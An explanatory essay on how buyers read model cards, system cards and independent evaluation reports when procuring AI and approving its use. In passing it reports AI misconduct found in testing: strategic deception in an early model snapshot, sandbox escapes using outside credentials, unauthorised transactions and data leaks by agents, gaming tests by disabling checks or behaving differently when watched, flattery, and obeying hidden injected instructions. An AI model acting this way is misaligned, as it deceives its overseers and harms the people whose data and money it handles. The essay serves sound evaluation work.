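# Independent evaluation reports in AI procurement and readiness decisions

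## The documents a buyer receives and the decision they inform

An independent evaluation report describes a test that someone other than the supplier ran on an AI model or on a product built around one. Companies and public agencies use these reports to choose an AI system, and later to decide whether their staff may start working with it. Buyers read them alongside two documents from the supplier. The model card is a developer's structured description of a single model, including its intended uses, test results and known limits. The system card is a developer's description of an assembled product, or of the release of a model together with its safeguards.

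A review team at a public agency that wants an assistant to summarise case files may have all three documents, several hundred pages in total, and still lack information it needs. TAIRC's *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports*, an essay from a research group that studies AI documentation and certifies nothing, starts from a team in this position. It notes that the team may not know which model the testers ran, which configuration the staff will get (the exact model version together with its settings, instructions, tools, data sources and filters), whether the results apply to that configuration, or whether an outsider could repeat the test. This can happen even if all three documents are accurate. For example, the testers may have used an earlier version, and the agency may be buying the model plus a document search and a reseller's filter that no tester saw.

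### What each document describes

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed model cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) because, they argued, people deploying trained models had no way of learning beforehand how those models behaved. For instance, commercial face recognition made far more errors on darker-skinned women, and this came out only after the products were in use. A model card is a one- or two-page record with nine sections: basic details including the version, intended use, factors that may change performance (the group of people, the camera, the lighting), metrics, evaluation data, training data, results broken down by those factors, ethical considerations, and caveats.

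"Model Cards for Model Reporting" includes an example card for a classifier that scores online comments for toxicity. The card excludes fully automated moderation from the intended uses, which is information a buyer can act on. It also shows that version 1 did badly on comments containing words like "gay" and "lesbian", and that version 5 did much better. A buyer who read the results for one version and received the other would have badly misjudged the product.

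Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a model card is only as good as the integrity of whoever writes it, and they doubted that cards could soon be standardised enough to prevent misleading ones. They proposed third-party auditing as one of several complements. Liang and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, examined about 32,000 cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. By TAIRC's account of the study, the sections on evaluation and limitations were among those that developers filled in least often, and a buyer needs those two sections more than most others.

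Large suppliers vary in how much they disclose, too. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration reported in *AI System Disclosures* (2024) that Meta broke down LLaMA's training data by source but described LLaMA 2's only as a "new mix of data from publicly available sources". OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, hardware and training method. A reader of such documents cannot easily tell whether a supplier lacks the missing information or has chosen not to share it.

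NTIA distinguishes system cards from model cards because a system card covers an entire AI system, often several models working together on a task. Meta had argued for such cards in 2022. Its image classifiers all predict what is in a picture, but one product uses them to flag harmful content and another to recommend posts, so a description of the classifier leaves out most of what matters about either product.

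A model's score can depend heavily on the system around it. Anthropic (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 pairs of political requests written from opposite sides and measured how often its answers acknowledged other points of view. The figure was 41.4 percent through the API, which developers use to build Claude into their own products, and 60.2 percent on Anthropic's chat site, where a standing instruction directs the model to treat viewpoints even-handedly. The chat-site figure therefore does not describe the product an agency buys when it connects through the API.

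An evaluation report is the record of one test: the question asked, the thing tested, the method, the results and their uncertainty. Suppose the headline result is 82 percent accuracy, a figure TAIRC uses as an example of a number that means little by itself. Several of the field's terms name what a reader still has to find out:

- The construct is the ability or property that the test should measure. Accuracy on exam questions may be a poor stand-in for sound summaries of case files.
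- Elicitation is the work testers do to draw out a model's performance, such as better prompts, tools or repeated attempts. With too little of it, 82 may be an underestimate.
- Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in the model's training data. It inflates the score.
- A confidence interval is a range, which testers compute from the test data, that shows how precisely they know a score. If the 82 percent comes from 100 questions, the interval runs from about 73 to 88.
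- External validity is the degree to which the result holds under the conditions of actual use.

Several kinds of evaluator produce these records. Suppliers test their own models, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 says the company ran most of the evaluations itself. Suppliers also bring in specialist firms. For the tests in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI used Gray Swan, which builds automated attacks on AI systems. The same card includes sections on evaluations by a government body, the UK's AI Security Institute, and a private evaluator, Apollo Research. Among academics, Stanford's HELM project publishes its prompts and model versions, and TAIRC reports that its researchers found conflicting scores from providers, benchmark owners and leaderboards. Buyers can also run or commission tests on their own tasks, using data the supplier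 has not seen. An independent evaluator neither built nor sells the system, but its degree of independence depends on its funding, its access and its control over publication.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic use the label

A buyer learns less than they should from whether a document is titled a model card or a system card. OpenAI called the document released with its downloadable gpt-oss models a model card because, it explained, other people would build the systems around those models. By that logic, a system card describes a product that OpenAI assembled. Its GPT-5 system card from August 2025 roughly fits. GPT-5 in ChatGPT was a router that passed requests to several models, but the card focused on two of them and put the others in an appendix.

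The GPT-6 Astra card fits less well. OpenAI published it on September 3, 2026 for one model, and by the end of the month had added appendices on two more models and on "dots", an always-on agent product that runs on Astra. OpenAI ran many of the safety tests without the safeguards used in the product, to check that the model's underlying behaviour met its standard. It ran the tests for users under 18 with the protections on. A buyer therefore finds results for both the bare model and the protected product in one system card. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covered two models from the start.

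Anthropic publishes a system card with every model release. The September 2026 card, which runs to more than 200 pages, covers two configurations of one model. They have identical weights (the numbers that training fixes) but different safeguards. Fable 5.1 is for general use, while Mythos 5.1, which has looser limits in areas such as biology, goes to vetted customers. Each section notes which of the two Anthropic tested. Anthropic ran its biological and chemical tests on Mythos 5.1 or on earlier snapshots with safeguards removed. This is a sensible way to find out what the model can do, but the results do not show what a Fable customer will get. Anthropic publishes its overall judgement of risk in a separate series of risk reports, which cover all its models at once and follow their own schedule.

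Anthropic's closest equivalent to the original model card is probably the set of short summaries on its website headed "Model Report", rather than either of these. The summaries give each model's uses, training data and selected test results. Because the names are confusing, TAIRC sensibly advises readers to disregard the label and look for where the author states what the document counts as the system.

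### When buyers read them

During market research, buyers rely mostly on model cards because they are public and free. The cards help buyers rule products out. A buyer who wanted fully automated moderation could have rejected the toxicity classifier after reading one line of its card.

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), sets the current minimum documentation requirements for US federal agencies buying language models. In each call for bids, an agency must request an acceptable use policy, "Model, System, and/or Data Cards", resources for users such as tutorials, and a channel for feedback. Agencies use these materials to check that a model is truthful and politically neutral, but they may also consider them when comparing offers if the call includes that factor. OMB notes that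 vendors seldom produce all three kinds of card, and it expects resellers to provide less information than developers.

The minimum list includes no independent test. If an agency decides it needs more, the evaluations OMB suggests requesting are the vendor's own bias tests and benchmark scores. A federal agency that wants an independent report therefore has to ask for one separately or do its own testing, which an earlier OMB memorandum on AI purchasing encourages where practicable.

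A contract can turn a vendor's description into an obligation. OMB tells agencies to state that OMB's transparency requirements are material to eligibility and payment, which supports ending the contract if the vendor refuses to fix a breach. It also tells agencies to consider requiring new disclosures whenever the vendor adds features to the model.

The buyer then makes the readiness decision, a recorded approval for the system to enter controlled deployment on stated conditions. Controlled deployment is real use with monitoring, a way to stop, and limits set by the buyer on users, tasks, volume, permissions or duration. The evaluation report matters most at this stage because the team has stopped comparing products and needs evidence about one configuration doing one job.

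Buyers review the documents again during a contract because suppliers change their products. They do not always learn much from the process. TAIRC's *A Minimum Viable Evidence Package for Public-Sector AI Procurement* reports that the US Government Accountability Office looked at 13 AI acquisitions in four federal agencies and found that none of the agencies was systematically collecting lessons from them.

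### Buying a system and approving its use

Approving an AI system means deciding whether particular people may use it for a particular task. This is separate from the purchase, which settles price, rights and who supplies what, although a signed contract can look like an approval and the same two people may handle both in a small organisation. The distinction matters because a single contract may well allow uses with very different risks. TAIRC notes that the same output can be low-risk as a private drafting suggestion and dangerous when staff treat it as an official finding.

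US federal rules treat buying a model and using it separately. OMB's language-model requirements apply to any such model an agency procures, however it plans to use it. The duties in a separate OMB memorandum, M-25-21, depend on the use. According to TAIRC, when AI output is a principal basis for decisions with serious legal or safety consequences, agencies must test before deployment and write an impact assessment that includes independent review and a signed acceptance of the risk. An agency can also buy a model without using it, or use one without buying it. If it downloads a free open-source model, it has signed no purchase contract, and OMB exempts it from the contract requirements but still wants due diligence before anyone uses the model.

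Keeping the purchase and approval decisions separate lets the agency refuse approval even after it has spent the money. However, an approval team may discover that it needs access for an outside tester, or notice of model updates, months after colleagues signed a contract that provides neither. The agency can avoid this by drafting the conditions for approval, at least roughly, before the bids arrive. TAIRC wants the first file in the package to come from the agency, setting out the task, the people it affects, the prohibited uses and the decisions that stay with officials. Without that file, the evaluators have no defined use to test against, and a vendor can win on fluency and speed.

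### Three records or one document

TAIRC argues that the model description, the system description and each test should remain separable records because each can change independently. If a supplier swaps the model but keeps the interface, the system card still looks familiar, but the old test results may no longer apply. Adding web browsing to an unchanged model leaves the model card accurate but changes the product's risks. A new prompt template in a test can make this year's scores incomparable with last year's, even if the product is unchanged. If one document runs these records together, an edit in one place can invalidate a claim in another without anyone noticing.

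A single comprehensive document has practical advantages over three separate ones, which repeat text, take more work to maintain and leave readers unsure where to look. NTIA already complains that idiosyncratic documents put a heavy burden on users, and three per supplier would do little to reduce it. Separate files, each with its own date, can also become inconsistent, whereas one card with a change log records all revisions in one place. On September 22, for example, OpenAI logged a correction to Astra's scores on HealthBench, a set of health questions, after finding a misconfiguration in its earlier runs, so anyone who opened the card after that could see that the scores had changed.

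TAIRC accepts much of this. It says one publication can be the entry point, as long as a reviewer can isolate each layer and trace every conclusion to a named test on a named version. References between records then replace most of the repeated text. A change log still leaves a problem, as the HealthBench correction shows. OpenAI revised the values in the main text, so an agency that had copied the old score into its bid file without saving the page would struggle to show where its number came from.

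For a buyer, keeping the two cards separate probably matters much less than keeping the evaluation report separate from them. The same supplier writes both cards, and merging them is only a minor inconvenience to the reader. An outside test has a different author and date, and often a different configuration. If a supplier's card includes a section on someone else's evaluation, the buyer should also ask for the evaluator's own report.

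## Checking that the version tested is the version on offer

Once a buyer has the evaluator's own report, the first thing to check is whether it covers the product on offer. Often it covers a closely related version, because outside evaluators tend to get a model before its release and the developer may keep changing it after they finish. Quartz described a 2025 case in *Anthropic's AI model could resort to blackmail*. Apollo Research assessed an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 and found more strategic deception than in any other leading model it had studied. Anthropic added mitigations to the final version, so a buyer who applied Apollo's finding to the released model would probably have judged it too harshly.

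A mismatch can also make the product look better than it is. The blogger Zvi noted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, his review of Anthropic's November 2026 release, that the nonprofit evaluator METR had tested an early version of the model that was stronger at AI research than the released one.

The buyer makes this clerical check by listing the tested and offered configurations side by side and asking the evaluator or supplier about every blank.

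### What the report has to identify

Canada's innovation department asks evaluators to report the version tested and any settings that could affect the results, in enough detail that others can repeat the test or relate it to their own use (ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*). For a buyer, that means the model version and its date, the sampling settings, the system prompt, the retrieval sources, the tools and their permissions, the filters, the language, the interface and the date of the test.

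A product name is not enough to identify the version tested. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes how, in spring 2025, OpenAI deployed a new version of GPT-4o, found that it flattered users, and rolled it back. OpenAI also changed the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before any user's question) of the version that stayed in production. A report on "GPT-4o" from those weeks could be about any of three configurations, and only a version identifier or a precise test date would show which. Dates also matter when comparing models. In its GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI warns that scores shown for older models may come from later versions of them and may differ from the scores it published at launch.

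Sampling settings affect a model's answers. The best known, temperature, sets how random the choice of each word is. Many current models also have an effort setting, which controls how long they reason before answering. Anthropic ran most of its capability tests on Claude Fable 5.1 at maximum effort. More effort usually helps, but on FrontierCode, a programming benchmark, the score peaked at medium effort. Above that, the model made small unrequested edits to other files, which the benchmark counts as failures. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI published scores across effort levels instead of a single score, so a buyer can find the score for the level it intends to pay for. Settings matter just as much in older kinds of AI, such as the match threshold in the facial recognition software that the UK's National Physical Laboratory tested.

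The system prompt can change a safety result a great deal. Anthropic sent Fable 5.1 harmful requests and measured how often its answers did not help with the harm. The rate was 94.67 percent through the API with no system prompt, and 99.53 percent on the chat site, where the prompt includes safety instructions. Bad answers were about eleven times as common through the API. Anthropic graded strictly, and many of the bad answers discouraged the user while still giving too much detail. Even so, Anthropic advises developers who build on the API to add their own safety instructions.

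The same test covered Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. Anthropic acknowledges that the model's output quality varies by language, so the result is of little use for judging an agency's conversations in Vietnamese.

Retrieval sources are the documents or web pages that a product searches before it answers. They affect results because the model bases its answers on whatever the search returns, including outdated policies. OpenAI measured GPT-5's factual errors with web browsing on and off, because ChatGPT browses by default and many API requests do not.

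A model's tools and permissions determine what actions it can take. OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplaces with email, browsers and sales software, and gave it deliberately ambiguous tasks. Without added instructions about when to ask for approval, the model made unauthorised transactions at a rate of 6.8 percent and leaked data at a rate of 4.3 percent. The tests were designed to provoke failures, so these figures do not predict rates in ordinary use. But a test in which the model could only write text would have missed these failures.

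Filters block certain requests or pass them to a different model. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 have the same weights, yet on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 engineering and science tasks, Mythos scored 60.9 percent and Fable 55.8 percent. The most likely reason is that Fable's stricter filters interrupted some of the work. But the gap is about twice its standard error, so chance may explain part of it.

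The interface is the app or connection through which requests reach the model, along with any ready-made setup inside it. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the company's configuration of GPT-6.2 Astra for lawyers scores higher than the general model on a legal benchmark. A law office that buys the general model should not expect the higher score.

### GPT-5 and its router

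No single column of test results described GPT-5 in ChatGPT, because a router chose between a fast model, gpt-5-main, and a slower reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking. The router based its choice on the type and difficulty of the conversation, the need for tools, and hints such as "think hard about this". When a user reached a usage limit, smaller "mini" versions took over. OpenAI kept retraining the router on signals such as how often users switched models by hand.

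The two main models, which the card focuses on, scored well above the smaller reasoning models. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions that the models answered without web access, gpt-5-thinking got 55 percent right, gpt-5-main 46 percent and gpt-5-thinking-mini 22 percent. If an agency's staff used gpt-5-thinking but asked half their questions after reaching the limit, when the mini model took over, their accuracy on such questions would be about 38 percent, a figure the card doesn't report. Browsing, which ChatGPT had on by default, would presumably have narrowed the gap between the models. The mini model also gave fewer wrong answers than gpt-5-thinking, 26 percent against 40, because it declined to answer more often. After the limit, staff would therefore have seen fewer wrong answers but more unanswered questions.

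One complaint in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the GPT-5 launch, was that a user who got a poor answer could not tell whether the router had picked the wrong model. An evaluator testing through ChatGPT would have had the same problem, so their score would reflect a mixture of models in unknown proportions. OpenAI could change those proportions the following week without changing any of the models.

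API customers were better off because OpenAI gave them direct access to gpt-5-thinking and its smaller versions, so they could match their product to a column in the card if the browsing setting was also the same. Another gap affected users of the "pro" setting, which runs the reasoning model with more parallel computation. OpenAI did not repeat its safety tests for that setting because it considered the existing results "strong proxies". That is reasonable for refusals, since the model is the same, but weaker for conduct on long tasks, where extra computation can change behaviour, as it did later when Fable 5.1 made unrequested edits at high effort.

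### How current cards describe the tested configuration

Anthropic's September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives buyers usable information about what was tested. It states near the front that results come from the final snapshots of the two models unless a section specifies otherwise. Its capability chapter adds that the standard configuration is maximum effort, default sampling settings and an average over five trials, and notes exceptions where they apply.

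However, the two chapters use the name "Fable 5.1" differently. In the capability chapter, it usually means the model with its filters on. The other chapter covers tests of harmful requests, which Anthropic ran without the extra safeguards it uses in production. Where that chapter distinguishes the two names, "Fable 5.1" means the chat site with a nearly final system prompt, and "Mythos 5.1" means the API with no system prompt. Copying the Fable figures from both chapters into one spreadsheet would therefore mix two configurations under one label.

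Anthropic also ran a smaller version of its behavioural audit on something closer to the whole product, with Fable's filters on and an older model able to answer requests they block. Anthropic found slightly worse conduct on several measures because the older model behaves less well. This is the most relevant part of the audit for ordinary customers, but it used about 720 investigations per model, compared with about 4,100 in the main audit.

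Version 5.2 replaced 5.1 on November 9, 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement of one model with two sets of safeguards. Blocked cybersecurity requests now go to Claude Opus 4.8 and blocked biology requests to Opus 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Three outside evaluators, including METR, tested the underlying model before release. A Fable customer would still need to ask whether any of them tested it with the filters and fallback models in place.

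Fallback can also distort a public ranking. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, Fable 5.2's score covers 113 of the 122 tasks because the leaderboard dropped nine in which a fallback model was used. A customer whose work resembles those nine tasks has no relevant score. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) adds that OpenAI's headline comparison on this test compared Astra at its "xhigh" effort level with Fable at maximum.

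OpenAI's table of workplace tests for GPT-6 Astra is a good example for other suppliers. It gives separate results for the bare model and for the model with a confirmation policy, an added instruction about when to stop and ask the user. OpenAI labelled the second set "default for users", so readers can see which results describe the product.

### A worked example

Suppose a county's social services department is considering an AI assistant for its caseworkers. An independent laboratory has tested the assistant's model, version 2.1, through the API in English, at temperature zero, with no system prompt, tools or filters. The supplier is offering version 2.1 with a system prompt, filters, and permission to search the department's case files and send email from staff accounts. The findings below are invented.

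| Finding in the report | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Misses details in documents longer than about 150 pages | Carries over | The same version will read the files, and search does not make it a better reader |
| Knows nothing of events after January 2026 | Carries over | This comes from training; search helps only where the files hold newer facts |
| Misstates a fact in 4 of 100 summaries of documents the testers supplied | Retest | Staff will get summaries of files that the search picks, and it may pick the wrong ones |
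| Refuses 95 of 100 harmful requests | Retest | The supplier's prompt and filters will change the rate |
| Obeys instructions hidden in a document in 3 of 100 attempts | Retest | The case files include letters from outsiders, and the product can now send email |
| Gives the same answer to a repeated question 92 times in 100 | Retest | The product runs at the supplier's temperature, not at zero |
| Solves 58 percent of programming tasks | Irrelevant | Caseworkers will not write code |
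| Translates well from English to Japanese | Irrelevant | The department has no such task |

Both findings that carry over to the offered product are limitations. This is fairly typical, because a weakness in reading tends to persist whatever the supplier builds around the model, while a good refusal rate depends on every layer of the system. The hidden-instruction finding changes most in importance. In the laboratory, a failure rate of 3 in 100 led to a few odd summaries, but in the offered product the same failure could send a family's file to a stranger.

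The table has no row for email sent to the wrong person because the laboratory did not give the model access to email. A gap like this is easy to miss when marking up someone else's findings, so the department should also go through the offer feature by feature and add a row for anything the report does not cover.

### Which changes void which results

Even when the version tested exactly matches the version on offer, the match does not last long. Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 after ten weeks, so a laboratory that needs three months to test and publish would have reported on a superseded model. TAIRC calls for each record to carry a revision history, and for a material change in one record to trigger a review of the records that depend on it. A buyer can do this on a small scale by noting beside each finding which parts of the configuration it depends on.

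Scores from an earlier model version don't apply to a new one until someone repeats the test. Newer versions are better on average, but the particular results a buyer cares about can improve or get worse. Anthropic gave its models more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed test environment, where most tasks were impossible without breaking out. Help Net Security reported that Mythos 5.1 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 21 percent of the tasks, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent. But Fable 5.1 handled harmful requests through the API worse than Fable 5, at 94.67 percent against 96.94. OpenAI found that its GPT-6.2 models had become less resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, and adjusted the refusals in response, according to the company's card as quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The old report is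 still useful for deciding what to retest first and as a baseline for the new scores.

A new system prompt mainly invalidates results about conduct, such as refusals, tone and asking for permission. With GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, adding the confirmation policy cut unauthorised transactions from 38.0 to 7.4 percent. With Astra, the same policy cut them from 6.8 to 4.3 percent but did not reduce data leaks, which went from 4.3 to 4.5 percent. The Sol figures show that conduct needs retesting after a prompt change, even if OpenAI's 2025 statement that system prompts affect a model's output less than further training does is true in general. Results about knowledge or reading probably still hold under a new prompt, so a spot check is enough.

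After a tool is added, findings about the model's writing mostly still hold, but any assurance that the product is safe no longer does, because the tool gives the model new ways to do damage and gives attackers new places to hide instructions. Gray Swan tested hidden-instruction attacks on Astra with safeguards on, across coding, tool use and computer use, and estimated an 8.5 percent chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 27.0 percent.

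If a supplier removes a filter, results from tests with the filter on no longer apply, and tests of the model without it become the better guide. If the supplier only loosens the filter, the filtered results apply less closely. Anthropic recorded about 55 percent fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with 5.1, so customers get the older fallback models less often. Suppliers also change filters between releases. After publishing Fable 5's card, Anthropic changed one of the model's safeguards to send blocked requests to an Opus model, then revised the card to match.

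A new user group is the easiest change to miss because the software stays the same. ISED points out that some tests represent typical users, while others represent specialists or people trying to misuse the model. If the county opened its assistant to claimants, the same error rate would do more harm, because a claimant may be less likely than a caseworker to notice a wrong benefit figure. Claimants would also ask different questions, and a few would try to trick the system, so the accuracy tests would need repeating with claimants' questions and the misuse tests with hostile ones.

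### When the supplier is a reseller

All of this assumes that the supplier knows what it is selling. Many public bodies buy AI through a reseller or as a feature inside other software, so they have two sets of changes to follow. The reseller controls its own prompt, search and filters, while the developer controls the model and sometimes a router and filters of its own. The reseller may learn of the developer's changes late or never. It can truthfully tell the county that it has changed nothing, even if the developer replaced the model that same week.

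OMB warns US agencies that when they buy through a reseller, the available information depends on how willing the developer is to cooperate through that reseller. The cards on OMB's minimum list come from the developer, so they cannot cover a filter the reseller added. Disclosure of a reseller's own prompts, filters and fine-tuning (extra training on top of the developer's) appears only on the longer list of things an agency may request if it decides it needs more. An agency buying through a reseller should request that disclosure every time.

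It should also ask which model identifier the reseller's software calls, and whether that identifier is fixed to one version or moves to the newest one automatically. This is the most useful question on the list, because a reseller can answer it from its own code without the developer's help. If the identifier is fixed and matches the report, the findings about the bare model can be used much as in the county's table. If it moves, the report describes the product only up to the developer's next release.

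A contract can require the reseller to pass on notices of change, but the reseller can only pass on those it receives. As a fallback, the buyer can keep a few dozen questions from its own work, run them every week or so, and compare the answers with earlier ones. This will catch a large change in the model, the router or a filter, but small changes won't stand out from the ordinary variation between answers. The comparison also cannot show who made a change.

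## What a report must say about how the test was run

OpenAI's 2025 report on o3 gave the model a score of 59 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about problems in laboratory work. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later got 44 percent from the same model. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, point to the answer format as a reason for the gap. OpenAI asked the model to pick one correct option from a list, while SecureBio asked for every correct option, which is much harder. The question sets also differed slightly. On OpenAI's version, o3 tied with an earlier model, o1, but on SecureBio's it scored nine points higher. A buyer can therefore misread a score, even for the right model, unless the evaluators recorded how they ran the test.

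*Best Practice* (July 2026) has the fullest list, for outside testers, of what that record should contain. It is joint guidance from ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, including the US, the UK, Japan and the EU. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) gives a checklist for tests of dangerous knowledge in chemistry and biology. Together with ISED's principles, these two lists give a buyer about a dozen entries to look for.

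### Purpose, construct, tasks and data

Evaluators should first state why they ran the test, such as to compare several models or to find out whether one could help a hacker. A reader who doesn't know the purpose cannot judge how the test was set up. For example, turning off a model's filters makes sense when testing what a hacker could do, but not when testing what caseworkers will see.

The construct, meaning the ability being tested, needs a definition precise enough to show what falls outside it. Otherwise, a reader cannot tell how far the evaluators' claim extends. The Network also wants evaluators to measure the parts of a compound skill separately. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 included a private set of 33 "Bioweapons knowledge questions", and Reed and colleagues found it unclear whether these tested recall of facts or the ability to plan, which would imply very different levels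 of danger. An agency has the same problem with a score for "document understanding", because the testers may have asked the model to find a date in a letter or to notice that two letters contradict each other.

Evaluators also have to explain how they chose the tasks, and whether they chose them before seeing any results. Otherwise, readers cannot rule out that the evaluators published only the tasks the model did well on. The Network considers it best practice to preregister a test, which means agreeing on the approach and objectives before collecting data. It also warns against tests that have become too easy. Once every leading model scores close to 100 percent, a test no longer helps anyone choose between them.

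The entry on data covers the kinds of question, their languages, whether they are public, and when they were written. ISED gives the example of asking who the current prime minister of Canada is. The answer changes, so a correct response will be marked wrong if the answer key is too old. Benefit rates and tax thresholds change too. Without the date, a reader can't check whether the answer key is too old or whether the questions were public before the model's training ended, which would raise the risk of contamination.

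### Prompts, elicitation and attempts

Reports should reproduce the prompts, or at least the template behind them. ISED notes that a prompt's language and writing style can determine the result. Testers tend to write careful, complete instructions, while a tired caseworker may type half a sentence. Without the wording, nobody can repeat the test or judge whether ordinary staff would get similar answers.

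For elicitation, a reader needs to know which prompts and settings the testers tried, which they dropped, and which questions they experimented on. If testers adjust a prompt on the same questions they later use for the final score, the prompt will be fitted to those questions. The Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in the field. It recommends splitting the questions into three sets: two to five questions for early exploration, 70 to 80 percent for tuning, and 20 to 30 percent held back until the end.

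Setting aside questions for tuning makes the published score less precise, because a laboratory with 200 questions would base the score on only 40 to 60 of them. The Network accepts that the percentages are a rule of thumb and that a very large test can set aside a smaller share. But if a report doesn't describe elicitation, a reader cannot tell whether the testers made too little effort or tuned too long on the wrong questions.

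A model can give different answers to the same task, even at temperature zero, for reasons such as how a provider batches requests. Evaluators should therefore run several attempts per task and report how many they ran. A model that always solves the same 60 tasks out of 100 and a model that has a 60 percent chance of solving each one both average 60 percent. Staff could learn which tasks to keep away from the first model, but the second could fail on any of them. Evaluators can't tell the two models apart from a single attempt per task, and readers can't tell them apart from a report that gives only the average.

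### Scores, graders and failures

The scoring method is the rule that turns answers into a number. A tool that shortlists job applicants may be good at keeping strong candidates or at screening out weak ones, and an employer may care much more about one than the other. An accuracy figure alone does not show which the tool does well. Readers also need to know the scoring method to compare the score with anyone else's, as the two virology results show.

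A report must also give readers something to compare a score with, such as the scores of human experts. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's chemistry and biology scores only with those of earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, Gemini was ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly level on the others, although the experts took a harder version of one of them. Readers of the original report could see that the model had improved but not whether it had reached expert level.

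Many evaluators now use a language model to grade the answers. The Network says they should check the grader against human judgements on a representative sample, and McCaslin and colleagues ask which model did the grading, how it did so, and whether anyone compared its grades with people's. Even a small grading error can be larger than the rate being measured. Suppose an assistant refuses 2 of every 100 legitimate requests, and the grader mistakes 3 percent of its ordinary answers for refusals. The report will put the refusal rate at about 5 percent. If the report describes no human check, a reader cannot tell how much of that rate comes from the grader's errors.

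A report must list its exclusions, the tasks or runs that the evaluators left out. If a laboratory runs 100 tasks, the model solves 72, and the laboratory then discards ten failed runs as technical errors, the score rises to 80 percent. The errors may have been real, but the buyer still needs to know about them if the supplier's product also crashes on long files. Without this list, readers cannot work out the denominator. In a current example, a leaderboard dropped nine tasks from Fable 5.2's score on Agents' Last Exam.

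Evaluators should also describe the failures they kept in the results. A summary that rounds a figure wrongly and one that invents a court order each count as one error, so buyers need a description of the errors to know which kind to expect. Some apparent successes are also failures. The Network lists models that searched for the answers online, disabled the checks they were failing, or found solution files left in the test environment. Other models behave differently when something in the prompt suggests a test. Evaluators find these cases by reading transcripts, so if a report doesn't mention a transcript review, readers have little reason to believe that a high score reflects real ability.

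The last entry is a note of what the evaluators withheld and why. Without it, a reader can't tell whether a test missing from the report was never run or was run but not published.

### The most a model can do and what it usually does

Safety testers generally want to know the most a model can do. A person who wants help with an attack can try hundreds of wordings and keep the one that works, so testers remove filters, tune prompts and allow repeated attempts. Most buyers want to know how the product usually performs when ordinary staff ask once at the default settings.

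The scoring method can greatly change a model's score. Suppose a model has a 30 percent chance of solving each task, independently on every attempt, and gets five attempts. If the testers count a task as solved when any attempt succeeds, a method known as pass@5, the model scores about 83 percent. If they average the attempts, it scores about 30 percent, and if they require at least three successes out of five, it scores about 16 percent. A report giving only the 83 percent figure would be accurate, but a department that bought the model because of it would get a tool that usually fails on a single attempt.

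The same score can also mean opposite things, depending on the purpose of the test. A pass@5 score of 80 percent on laboratory troubleshooting is a serious warning in a safety test, because an attacker needs only one good answer. The same score for summarising case files is poor, because a model that fails on nearly three in four attempts could achieve it, and staff may not know which attempt to trust. Weak elicitation makes a dangerous model look harmless, while heavy elicitation makes an unreliable product look dependable.

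A report that gives an attack success rate must also say how many attempts the rate covers. Gray Swan's 8.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra was the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts, or roughly 0.6 percent per attempt if the attempts were independent. A supplier could truthfully quote either figure, but the 15-attempt figure is the better guide for an agency that receives letters from strangers every day.

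Tests of usual performance still involve some elicitation. The Network says the aim is to make sure the result reflects how the model would perform in practice, which means using prompts, tasks and settings close to those of the real job. A test of maximum performance is also useful to buyers because it sets a ceiling. If specialists with tuned prompts and ten attempts could not make a model read a handwritten form, caseworkers won't manage it either. The ceiling is also fairly realistic for work that software can check automatically, such as code with a good set of tests, because the buyer can let the product retry until it passes, but very little casework can be checked this way.

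A buyer can usually tell from the entries on purpose, elicitation and attempts which kind of test a report describes, even if the evaluators never use the word "maximum".

### Four reporting standards and their gaps

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft of a guide, NIST AI 800-2, on January 30, 2026. NIST, the US standards agency, wrote the guide mainly for technical staff who run tests at developers, outside evaluators and organisations deploying AI. It also invited comments from procurement specialists as users of the reports. The guide covers setting objectives, choosing benchmarks, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. It applies only to automated benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with automatic scoring) for language models and agents built on them. Comments closed on March 31. NIST appears not to have issued a final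 version since, and the Network's July document still refers readers to the January draft.

The Network built on that draft and addressed its own document to third-party evaluators, especially new ones with limited money. Its advice on elicitation is more specific, but it leaves out how to interpret results, which a buyer would most like help with, and it assumes that evaluators use existing tests instead of writing their own. It also excludes attacks on safeguards, agents that use tools, and "propensity" tests of how a model tends to behave. An evaluator could follow all of this advice and still have no method for testing whether the county's assistant emails a family's file to a stranger.

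ISED's principles apply to everyone who evaluates AI, from developers to academics, and are not limited to automated tests. They are the easiest of the four to read and the only ones that discuss at length what to withhold and from whom. ISED also asks evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer. But the principles are general. ISED sets no minimum number of attempts or required level of grader accuracy, and it calls the amount of test data to hold back an open question. For the layout of a report, it refers readers to a template from NIST's AI testing centre.

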